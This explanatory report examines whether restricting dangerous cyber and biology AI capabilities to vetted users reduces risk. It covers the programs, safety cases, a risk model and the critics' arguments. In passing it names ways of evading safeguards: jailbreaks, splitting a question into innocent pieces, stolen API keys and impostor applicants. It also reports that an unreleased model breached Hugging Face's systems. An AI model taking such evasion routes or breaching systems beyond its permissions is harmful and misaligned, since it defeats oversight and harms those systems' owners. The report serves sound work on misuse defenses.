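# Does limiting dangerous AI capabilities to vetted experts reduce risk?

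## How AI companies limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users

AI developers use trusted-access programs to give selected people and organizations capabilities that they keep from the general public. The developer checks who applicants are, where they work and what they want the model for, then relaxes some of its usual restrictions for those it approves, who are called vetted users. It also limits and monitors their use, and can remove them from the program. Anthropic and OpenAI run such programs for cybersecurity, and OpenAI also runs them for biology.

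The programs exist because much of the useful knowledge in both fields is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A hospital's security engineer might ask a model to find flaws in the hospital's patient portal, and a criminal planning to extort the hospital could type the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that may come before a patch or a break-in. In biology, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes software that helps vaccine developers by predicting how an emerging virus behaves, but that someone else could misuse to design a more harmful variant. The wording of a request often doesn't show whether its purpose is legitimate, but facts about the person making it might.

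A developer knows almost nothing about ordinary users, so it restricts them by subject. It trains its models to refuse plainly malicious requests. It also runs blocking classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers and stop those they classify as hazardous. If a user gets past the main model's safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of prompting designed to do this, the classifier can still block the answer.

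These filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the biology blocks on its public model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because too many were false alarms. It still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which shuts out virologists with ordinary projects.

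A developer can offer the same model as both a public product and a restricted one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) presents Fable 5 as the step that made the Mythos model broadly available while blocking dual-use cyber work. Vetted users get an unfiltered model, meaning one with some or all of its blocking classifiers disabled, though none of the programs described below disables all of them. The concern is uplift, or how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Developers rely on vetting to keep that uplift from people who would misuse it, and they include vetting in their safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

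### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

From April to October 2026, Anthropic ran two cyber programs. Project Glasswing gave organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most cyber-capable family of models. An earlier, single-level version of the Cyber Verification Program lowered the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic merged the two programs on October 6. The merged program, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, has three tiers. All three include the same models, up to Claude Mythos 5.2, but they differ in how much the safeguards allow.

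| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
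| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks (currently longer) | None set |

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner commissions to find the system's weak points. A red team is a group that carries out such attacks professionally, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only the Defense tier, and running such infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access.

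An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Red Team Access requires more specific evidence, which depends on the kind of applicant. An established testing firm needs one item from a short list, such as an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit for a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered as a business for at least a year, describe its services publicly, employ at least two testers with recognized certificates, and provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house red team must prove that the company has a security program,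 name its team lead, and provide certificates, published work or a redacted report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Most of this evidence helps show whether the organization is real and its people are competent, but very little of it could show what any one of them intends.

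The security controls are less certain, because applicants only declare that they are in place. They mostly protect the passwords, accounts and API keys (codes that let software use a model) that give access. Defense applicants declare that they use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working. From December 15, 2026, the Defense tier will also require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team applicants already declare phishing-resistant authentication, along with company-domain accounts, devices under the organization's control, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Specialized applicants add single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

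Anthropic can verify some of these promises by technical means. In the Claude Console, its platform for developers, a Red Team or Specialized workspace stays inactive until an administrator turns off API keys, which is stricter than the weekly replacement that the applicant attested to. The Console also counts seats, including one for every administrator, and if an organization exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. Anthropic cannot verify background checks this way. The employer attests to them, and Anthropic's list of controls does not specify what a check must cover or how recent it must be.

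A "vetted user" is often someone whose employer passed Anthropic's identity check and then gave them access. When an organization applies, Anthropic checks the organization and the person who submits the application. An administrator can later add colleagues without applying again. In the two upper tiers, those colleagues must belong to the team named in the application. Defense Access has no such rule, and on a Team plan it applies to every user of the account.

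Approval covers work on the organization's own systems and independent bug hunting within the rules of a bounty program. Serving clients requires separate approval. Anthropic will consider services in which the firm's own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished, reviewed work, as well as defensive products whose customers cannot steer the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. The company's reasoning, set out in August, is that the riskiest behavior occurs when users have direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model, while someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less to work with.

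Anthropic requires data retention from program participants so that it can watch for misuse, and by default it requires human review of automated safety flags. However, an organization that already holds a retention exemption for the Fable or Mythos models may use every model in the program for internal work with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic does not keep the prompts and answers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a planned middle option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as zero data retention combined with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible organizations will be able to store the data in cloud infrastructure that they control. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of flags, so Anthropic opens the program there only to organizations with a retention exemption.

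In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule catches only people who state their intent. Approved users still run into some blocks on work that their tier permits, and the program does not change the safeguards on biology. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Those who request an upper tier but qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues.

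Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized, the top tier, "in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and list the work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

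### OpenAI's programs for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most cyber-capable model. The program began with automated identity checks and soon added further tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In June the company folded it into Daybreak, a larger security project. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that Daybreak also included a specialized cyber model and a code-scanning agent. The access program is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorized attack work.

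Anthropic gives every tier the same models and varies the safeguards, while OpenAI varies both. OpenAI's Blue tier lowers refusals on somewhat older models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but keeps the public safeguards on the newest ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Its Red tier lowers refusals on the newest models too and adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized model. The stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. The two companies differ most in what they offer individuals. An independent researcher can apply to OpenAI only for Blue, which doesn't lower refusals on its latest models. If Anthropic approves the same researcher for Defense Access, they get Mythos 5.2 with safeguards adjusted for defensive work.

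On account security, though, OpenAI is the stricter of the two toward individuals. An individual must be at least 18, hold a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, which OpenAI checks for during the application. The required settings also disable password sign-in. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that an outside company, Persona, checks an organization's business identity, and OpenAI then decides whether the organization is eligible and suitable. Red customers must enforce single sign-on. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list, which makes a stolen API key much less useful to an outsider. Approval does not include zero data retention. Reduced refusals are off by default, and an administrator has to enable them for particular users or projects.

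OpenAI's first scheme in biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was small and limited to select institutions. It allowed more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocked anything associated with weaponization. There are now two main routes. One gives vetted organizations access to OpenAI's general models for biological research. The other gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of life sciences models that OpenAI released to qualified US companies in April 2026 and to eligible organizations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists the requirements for admission: legitimate research with clear public benefit, adequate governance against misuse, and access restricted to approved users in secure environments.

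GPT-Rosalind has a Discovery tier for everyday scientific work and a Research tier for frontier biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Organizations must pass a harder review for the Research tier, but are then monitored less strictly than those in Discovery. Laboratories at US universities have a separate route to access through their lead scientist, and a university email address does not extend one lab's approval to other departments. Both tiers cover internal work only.

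The contract for the general-model route, in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, deals more directly with insiders who misuse legitimate access. The customer warrants that it has misconduct policies with reporting channels, baseline insider-risk controls, and a named person responsible for monitoring insider threats and overseeing the access. It must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access to OpenAI within 24 hours. The contract gives background checks as an example of a control, to be used "where appropriate". OpenAI again relies on the customer's word for all of this, though giving false information is a material breach of contract.

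### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal for biological tools

Vetting people before giving them access to dangerous physical materials is an old idea. US law lets only registered laboratories and cleared staff hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on an official list. Companies that make synthetic DNA also screen their customers. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed similar vetting for biological AI tools, which are trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. These are mostly specialized research models, often from academic groups, and many add little to the risk of misuse.

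Carter and Butchello drew on six case studies, interviews with 15 further experts and a workshop to sort tools into four risk levels by their potential for misuse. A model that scores whether proteins will interact is in the lowest level, while one trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data is in the highest. A tool ranks higher if it relies on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

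The second consideration is whether the user receives the full model, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or only sends requests through an API to a model on the developer's servers. A capable user who has the full model can remove its safeguards and pass on copies. If the developer posts the model publicly, it becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and nobody can control who uses it after that. Carter and Butchello therefore ask less of users who only send requests.

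| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automated check of an email address or phone number and showing an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To establish a reason for access, the developer verifies identity more firmly, by video call or official ID, and looks for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or an employer with a relevant mission. For a specific project, the developer also reads the plans, checks funding documents or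 institutional oversight, and may contact a colleague who knows about the work. DNA companies check risky orders even more strictly and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

The paper warns that measures of legitimacy tend to favor established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria for that reason. The paper presents its checks as guidance and accepts that decisions will depend on good-faith judgment. The checks focus mainly on the person and the purpose, and include nothing like the cyber programs' hardware keys and device rules, which guard against someone else getting hold of a legitimate user's access.

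### Excluding, deterring, detecting and revoking

A vetting program may exclude people, deter them, detect misuse or revoke access. A rule that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Exclusion happens before anyone gets access to the model. Identity checks and evidence of past work are meant to stop impostors, people who lie about who they are or what they want in order to pass vetting. These checks do little to stop a real employee of a real firm who means harm. How much exclusion achieves also depends on the base rate, the share of would-be misusers among all applicants. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

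Vetting can deter misuse by people who pass the checks. Someone who has handed over a passport and a selfie knows that misuse could lead back to them. Customer companies also have a reason to prevent misuse by their staff, since OpenAI's biology terms require most customers to cover third-party claims arising from use that breaks the rules. But deterrence works only on people who expect someone to notice and who care about the consequences, and it doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

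Companies detect misuse through retained data, automated flags and human reviewers. Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of a user's queries could pick out unusual use. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Zero data retention makes detection harder because reviewers cannot go back to earlier conversations. The 24-hour notice in OpenAI's biology terms helps only if the customer notices the misuse first.

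Hosted models have a clear advantage over released ones because developers can revoke access to them. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend a customer without a refund. Governments can also force a developer to cut off access. In June 2026, a US export order shut down some versions of Anthropic's Mythos and cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while the security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco kept their preview access, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Later that month, Anthropic began restoring access for selected organizations with the government's permission, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity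 AI model*. Developers can therefore withdraw and restore access even for users who have done nothing wrong, but withdrawing it does not remove exploits that users have already saved.

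## The case that vetting users reduces risk

Supporters of vetting argue that it reduces risk because fewer people have the dangerous capability, and the developer knows who they are, can log what they do, and can cut off their access. Under this argument, vetting can work even if some vetted users are untrustworthy, as long as fewer dangerous people get access and those who do keep it for less time.

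### What a filter cannot know

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the argument most directly. A blocking classifier has to guess whether a dual-use request, which Wybitul places in a "grey zone", is legitimate, so it refuses some people with good reasons and lets through some with bad ones. A better classifier doesn't solve this, because the information it needs isn't in the conversation. Anyone can claim in a chat to work at a hospital, but a government ID or a biosafety certificate that a third party will confirm is harder to fake.

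Letting grey-zone questions through is risky because an attacker can split a question that the model would refuse into a series of ordinary ones that it would answer. Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default and letting users unlock a category of knowledge by proving something about themselves. Experts in each field would break a dangerous activity into separate pieces of knowledge, judge how often each piece serves harmless and harmful ends, and decide what proof to require. In pathogen biology, for example, basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, moderately risky material would require an ID check, and the riskiest would require biosafety certification. Splitting up a question would then help an attacker much less, because many of the pieces would also require proof.

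SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* suggests that specialists can agree on which requests to restrict to vetted users, at least for sample questions. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts and validated them by consensus over three rounds. They decided that models should refuse 249 of the prompts for everyone and answer another 149 only for verified researchers. Vetting could matter for those 149. The benchmark tests how models handle the prompts, not whether the verified researchers should be trusted with the answers.

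The burden on ordinary users looks small. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, one well-known set of classifiers already refuses roughly 0.5% of queries by mistake. Commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul expects these checks mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators, and relies on professional certification for the riskiest material.

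The effect of vetting on safety depends on whether a model currently answers everyone or refuses everyone. If it answers everyone, adding a check denies access to some attackers, so even an imperfect check reduces risk. If it refuses everyone, offering verification helps legitimate users but cannot improve safety and may reduce it. The programs at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly take this second approach, lifting restrictions for verified users that still apply to everyone else. Wybitul argues that developers can make verification strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries", but this is an assumption rather than a test result.

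Supporters reasonably reply that strict filters on the public model and vetted access depend on each other. A developer can keep the filters strict more easily if people with real needs can get access another way. Those people also have less reason to look for jailbreaks, which might otherwise spread to people with worse intentions.

### Watching users after approval

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind treat vetting as one of several safeguards. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they argue that restricting a capable model to vetted groups and uses reduces the "surface area" an attacker can try to exploit. They would ask applicants to state their intended use, much as universities make scientists submit protocols for dual-use research, and then check over time whether the user's queries match it.

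Proposals for vetting users take much of their detail from banking. Banks must form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's identity, and they look harder at riskier customers, for example by tracing who really owns a company. They also watch for sudden jumps in activity or a change in who owns an account. An AI developer could do the same and also read an applicant's past queries before granting access.

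American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, and lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. AI users can similarly break a forbidden question into smaller ones. A bank can detect splitting only if it knows that the small payments come from one customer, and a developer can detect it more easily if it knows who is behind each account. If users are anonymous, an attacker can spread the pieces across several accounts that nobody connects.

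Shah and colleagues suggest copying the banking rules, but they don't estimate how much crime those rules prevent, and they call access control in AI "an emerging area". Their stronger argument is for combining layers. Classifiers, human reviewers and identity checks tend to fail in different ways, so an attacker who gets past one may still be stopped by another. However, a vetted user with the classifiers turned off faces one fewer layer.

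Carter and Butchello, in the NTI proposal for biological tools, treat controlled access as the foundation for other safeguards, since a developer can screen requests and follow up on odd ones only if it hosts the model. They also argue that controlled access need not shut scientists out. A hosted version with light checks may reach more of them than an open release would, because many lack the computing power or skill to run a large model from its files. They concede that many of the monitoring methods they envision are underdeveloped.

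The timing of a restriction matters too. Yassif, writing for NTI in February 2026, argues that trying to remove existing infectious-disease data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health work. But most of the data that future biological models will need does not exist yet, so there is still time to decide who gets it. Yassif presents managed access as part of a layered defense and does not specify how broad the restrictions would have to be.

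### The vetted-user claim in a real safety case

Developers have built this reasoning into their formal safety documents. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists "Trust-based Access" as a claim that can support a deployment, meaning that the people who gain access will not use the model in a way that risks severe harm. This claim is about the users' character, and the framework lists it separately from the claims that the model resists jailbreaks and that monitors will catch malicious users. OpenAI also committed to choosing a measure of effectiveness and a required threshold for each safeguard. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

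Anthropic has published a fuller argument. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. These are for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It then sets out seven ways to get that much help:

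1. Use a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field, that is already public.
2. Discover such a jailbreak alone.
3. Get a secret one from someone else, perhaps on a black market.
4. Exploit the exemption that a vetted user has from the classifiers.
5. Steal the model's weights.
6. Use a copy without safeguards that another thief has spread.
7. Get dangerous help without any of these, for example through questions that look harmless.

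Anthropic considered the first route the most likely and built its defenses mainly around it. The fourth route covers both an impostor who wins approval and a thief who takes over an approved customer's access, for example by stealing an API key. Anthropic judged this route "overall unlikely", reasoning that vetting puts significant obstacles in the way, that customers have to meet security requirements, and that Anthropic monitors how vetted customers use the model and watches for leaked keys. It hired outside firms to look for markets in stolen keys, particularly keys from organizations with exemptions.

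A companion document, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes who could qualify for an exemption. Anthropic gave exemptions to organizations it already had a relationship with, and checked their legitimacy, basic security and record of following its rules. Each exemption switched off only certain classifier actions, and Anthropic could switch them back on. These details make "unlikely" more believable, since an impostor would have needed a real organization with a clean history. But the judgment is about customers Anthropic already knew, so it doesn't automatically apply to a program that accepts applications from strangers.

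Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to set criteria for giving vetted users a model with reduced safeguards, and to demonstrate that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". It suggested controls such as vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and a plan for incidents. Since the exemption removes classifiers, "equivalent" seems to mean that these controls together should protect about as well as the classifiers would have.

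There is much more public evidence for the classifiers than for the vetting. Anthropic reports a public contest on an earlier version of the classifiers in which 339 people got past the defenses on a first test question, but only four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. The version nearing release blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts that applied known jailbreaks to harmful biology questions. Anthropic also offered outsiders up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The section that is supposed to meet the standard for vetting is two sentences long. In it, Anthropic states that some users with legitimate business needs get models without the real-time classifiers and that it vets these users manually. The section includes no rejection rate, no count of exempt customers and no exercise in which a hired team tried to win approval under false pretenses.

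The companion document claims only that the approach meets the goal of "establishing criteria", which is the first half of the requirement. Anthropic redacted the public version and says the internal one contains more detail, so the demonstration may be there. Outsiders can see only the claim and a plausible list of reasons for it. Anthropic chose reports of leaked credentials as the signal for checking whether its access controls still work, but such reports would reveal only thieves and would miss impostors and insiders.

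Anthropic's reorganized *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July, keeps access controls for exempt users among the company's planned protections. It also recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products. A complete argument would have to cover vetted users, since they are also individuals using those products.

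### Turning safeguard tests into a risk estimate

A full argument of this kind must connect a test result, such as "our testers took 50 hours", to the conclusion that "the risk is low". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. The team included researchers from the AI safety organization Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

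The developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers then try to get the model to fulfill them, and the developer plots how many requests each tester has completed against the hours spent evading safeguards. The developer doesn't ban testers during the main test, because constant bans would disrupt it. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the testers' hours.

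The next step is to ask whether the delay would make real attackers give up. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) is the distribution of attempts by the time *t* that attackers are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after investing that much. Safeguards stretch *p*(*t*), so attackers need more time for the same chance of success. An attacker who needs *r* answers and can use *Q* a day gets them from an unguarded model in *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards raise that to *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *E*(*r*) is the evasion time that the testers measured. To find the added risk, the developer calculates *R* with the guarded model and subtracts *R* for a world without the model.

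Even if every safeguard can be beaten, the delay can make many attackers give up. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day. The work takes 30 days without safeguards, or 90 if evading them takes another 60. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 90, the safeguards stop seven-eighths of the attackers who would otherwise have got all their answers.

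Safeguards can also weaken after release, so the developer keeps testing and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, which left enough time to fix it. They describe the whole analysis as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of which come from expert surveys.

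The safety case doesn't model vetted users. Its attackers are all novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Identity checks appear only as an obstacle to opening a new account after a ban. An appendix lists access for verified groups, such as university virologists, as a type of safeguard, but the risk calculation doesn't include it. One of the main claims is that the model can add risk *only* by helping novices along a particular path. A developer that exempts expert customers from its safeguards would need a separate argument about them to make that claim.

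A vetted user with the relevant classifiers off has little or nothing to evade, so *E*(*r*) is close to zero and 40% of the attackers in the invented example would still get their answers. For vetting to reduce risk, it would have to lower *a*, the number of attempts, or monitoring would have to catch a user before the 30 days are up. Both effects can be tested. With few changes, the team that tries to beat the identity checks after a ban could try to get approved for a trusted-access program, with experts estimating the effect of tricks that would be illegal to try. A developer could also have an approved colleague imitate a slow misuse campaign and count the days until somebody notices.

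### A sum with three terms

A rougher calculation can bring vetted users in. Under a trusted-access program, harm can come from vetted users who misuse their access, from people who obtain a vetted user's access, and from outsiders who get past the public filters or find a substitute:

total harm = vetted users + leaked access + outsiders

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose 100 million ordinary people and 10,000 experts who could pass vetting would use a fully open model, and one person in a million in each group is ill-intentioned. Suppose also that, with the full capability, an ill-intentioned ordinary person would cause one unit of expected harm and an ill-intentioned expert would cause 100.

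If the model is open to everyone, the 100 million users include 100 ill-intentioned people, who account for 100 units. The 10,000 experts include an average of 0.01 ill-intentioned people. Each ill-intentioned expert accounts for 100 units, so the experts add 1 unit, for a total of 101.

Now the developer filters the public model and exempts the 10,000 experts, who still account for 1 unit. A leak gives 50,000 more people access, and at one in a million they add 0.05. Of the 100 ill-intentioned outsiders, 5% get through the filter, which adds 5. The total falls to about 6.

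This calculation assumes that both groups have the same share of ill-intentioned people. Nearly all of the reduction in risk comes from keeping the capability from most of the public. This supports the case for vetting, because the result holds even if interviews and ID checks can't detect bad intentions. But it is the filters that block the public, and a developer could also apply them to everyone, without exempting experts. Experts would then have the same 5% chance of getting through as anyone else. The table adds this third policy and changes one input at a time.

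| Change to the example | Open to everyone | Filters for everyone | Filters, with vetted users exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 5.05 | 6.05 |
| Half of ill-intentioned outsiders get through | 101 | 50.5 | 51 |
| The leak reaches 20 of the 100 ill-intentioned outsiders | 101 | 5.05 | 25 |
| One vetted user in 10,000 is ill-intentioned | 200 | 10 | 105 |
| Everyone can get an equally good substitute | 101 | 101 | 101 |

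Vetted access never does worse than open release here, because anyone who has access under vetting would also have it under open release. But vetting can lose its whole advantage, most surely if a rival or open-weight model offers the same help. Weak filters reduce the advantage in proportion to their weakness.

The example understates the danger of the leak because it assumes the 50,000 are a random sample of the public, which people who go looking for stolen access to a restricted model are not. If one in 2,500 of them is ill-intentioned, the leak reaches 20 dangerous people and the total quadruples.

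Compared with keeping the filters on for everyone, exempting vetted users adds risk in every row except the last. The exemptions add 1 unit in the starting example, and 95 units if one vetted user in 10,000 is ill-intentioned. So whether vetting reduces risk depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Vetting greatly reduces risk if the developer would have released the capability to everyone. If it would have kept the filters on for everyone, the good that vetted users do with the exemptions has to justify them.

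The benefits of exemptions might offset the one unit of harm they add. That unit is about a fifth of the harm that remains with filters for everyone, so vetted defenders would offset it by preventing a fifth of that harm, for instance by patching software before criminals found the flaws. Giving researchers a legitimate route would also offset it if fewer jailbreaks then circulated and the share of ill-intentioned outsiders who get through fell from 5% to 4%. Neither benefit would come close to offsetting 95 units.

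The most important number, then, is the share of vetted users who mean harm, and a clean record is weak evidence of it. If the share is one in a million, a program with 10,000 users has a 99% chance of containing no such person. If it is one in 10,000, the chance is still 37%. Even if every such person caused an incident that the developer noticed, a record with no incidents would favor the lower share by less than three to one.

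## The case that it does not, or not enough

Critics object to vetting for different reasons, and their remedies conflict. Some think vetting gives dangerous capabilities to the people most able to misuse them. Others think attackers will soon have those capabilities anyway, while defenders wait for approval. A third group would keep certain knowledge out of AI models altogether, so that even vetted users couldn't get it.

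### Vetting admits the most capable people

Vetting selects for people who have the skill to misuse the model, because the certificates and published work that help a firm qualify for programs such as Anthropic's Red Team Access are also evidence of that skill.

The best-known warning about relying on trusted staff comes from nuclear security. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They argue that careful screening can make an organization less alert. Casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal, whereas intelligence agencies and many nuclear organizations regard their staff as a screened elite and keep stressing their loyalty, partly because it helps morale. Their managers can come to believe that insider threats are a problem only for other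 organizations, and may assume that a well-liked colleague must be trustworthy.

Bunn and Sagan argue that background checks don't justify this confidence, because the checks often miss existing warning signs and people can change after they pass. An employee may develop a grievance or adopt a new ideology, or a criminal may threaten the employee's family. Colleagues who notice something wrong may keep quiet because reporting it is troublesome or seems like someone else's job. Other insiders break a rule to save time, or do something reckless to draw attention to a danger. Screening for disloyalty won't find them, because they don't think they are doing harm.

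Bunn and Sagan still want organizations to screen staff, but not to relax other protections as a result. They recommend protections that work even when managers believe everyone is honest, and that withstand several insiders acting together. They also recommend especially strong monitoring of the staff who know most about the security system.

Trusted-access programs turn off some classifiers for approved users. With the lighter monitoring in GPT-Rosalind's Research tier and Anthropic's zero-retention exemptions, vetting users at admission also replaces some of the later checks on what they do.

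The finding about nuclear thefts is weaker evidence against vetting than it looks. If fences and guards keep outsiders away, insiders will commit most of the remaining thefts, however few there are. Bunn and Sagan accept that serious insider threats may well be rare in nuclear security, and base their case on how much damage a single insider could do. That potential damage is a good reason to watch vetted users closely, but it doesn't show that admitting only vetted users is worse than admitting everyone.

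*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) makes a related criticism of biosecurity policy, which is that policymakers tended to assume that dangerous people work outside government, university and company laboratories. The three social scientists attended scientific and policy meetings on synthetic biology, where discussion of risk kept returning to amateur "biohackers". DNA companies mostly screened customers by checking that the address belonged to a legitimate organization, not a home or post office box. Bruce Ivins, the US government anthrax researcher whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would have passed that check.

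Marris and colleagues also stress tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn by working alongside others and cannot get from published papers. If making biological weapons requires a lot of it, professionals are better placed to make them than the outsiders whom policies are meant to exclude. But Marris and colleagues don't simply recommend stricter vetting of professionals, because they doubt that tests can reliably measure trustworthiness. They point out that Ivins had undergone an evaluation.

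Later writing on biosecurity also treats insiders as a serious problem. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* ranks them among the most challenging risks in high-containment research and calls for technical, procedural and cultural measures, since surveillance alone is not enough. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center connects the problem to AI, arguing that the need for laboratories, trained staff and specialized equipment still hinders misuse, but that insider threats can weaken those barriers. A malicious scientist at an approved laboratory may already have access to all three.

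In a January 2026 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Richard Moulange, then at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued that developers have concentrated too much on novices. Moulange said AI gives the most dangerous help to people in the middle of the skill range, such as biologists with doctorates. If so, many of the people admitted to a vetted-access program for biology are in the group that gains most. Yet Moulange supports "trusted tester" schemes. According to Wiblin's summary, Moulange would give biodefense researchers early access to new models, including versions without safeguards, and use existing government security clearances to vet the researchers. One can therefore accept that skilled people are the main danger and still want to give some of them access, provided that the checks are strict.

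### Attackers get the capability while defenders wait

Many security professionals complain instead that restrictions on access are too tight. In June 2026 Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led an open letter asking the US government to lift its export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories on the first evening, including executives and researchers from Sophos, Nvidia and other companies. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

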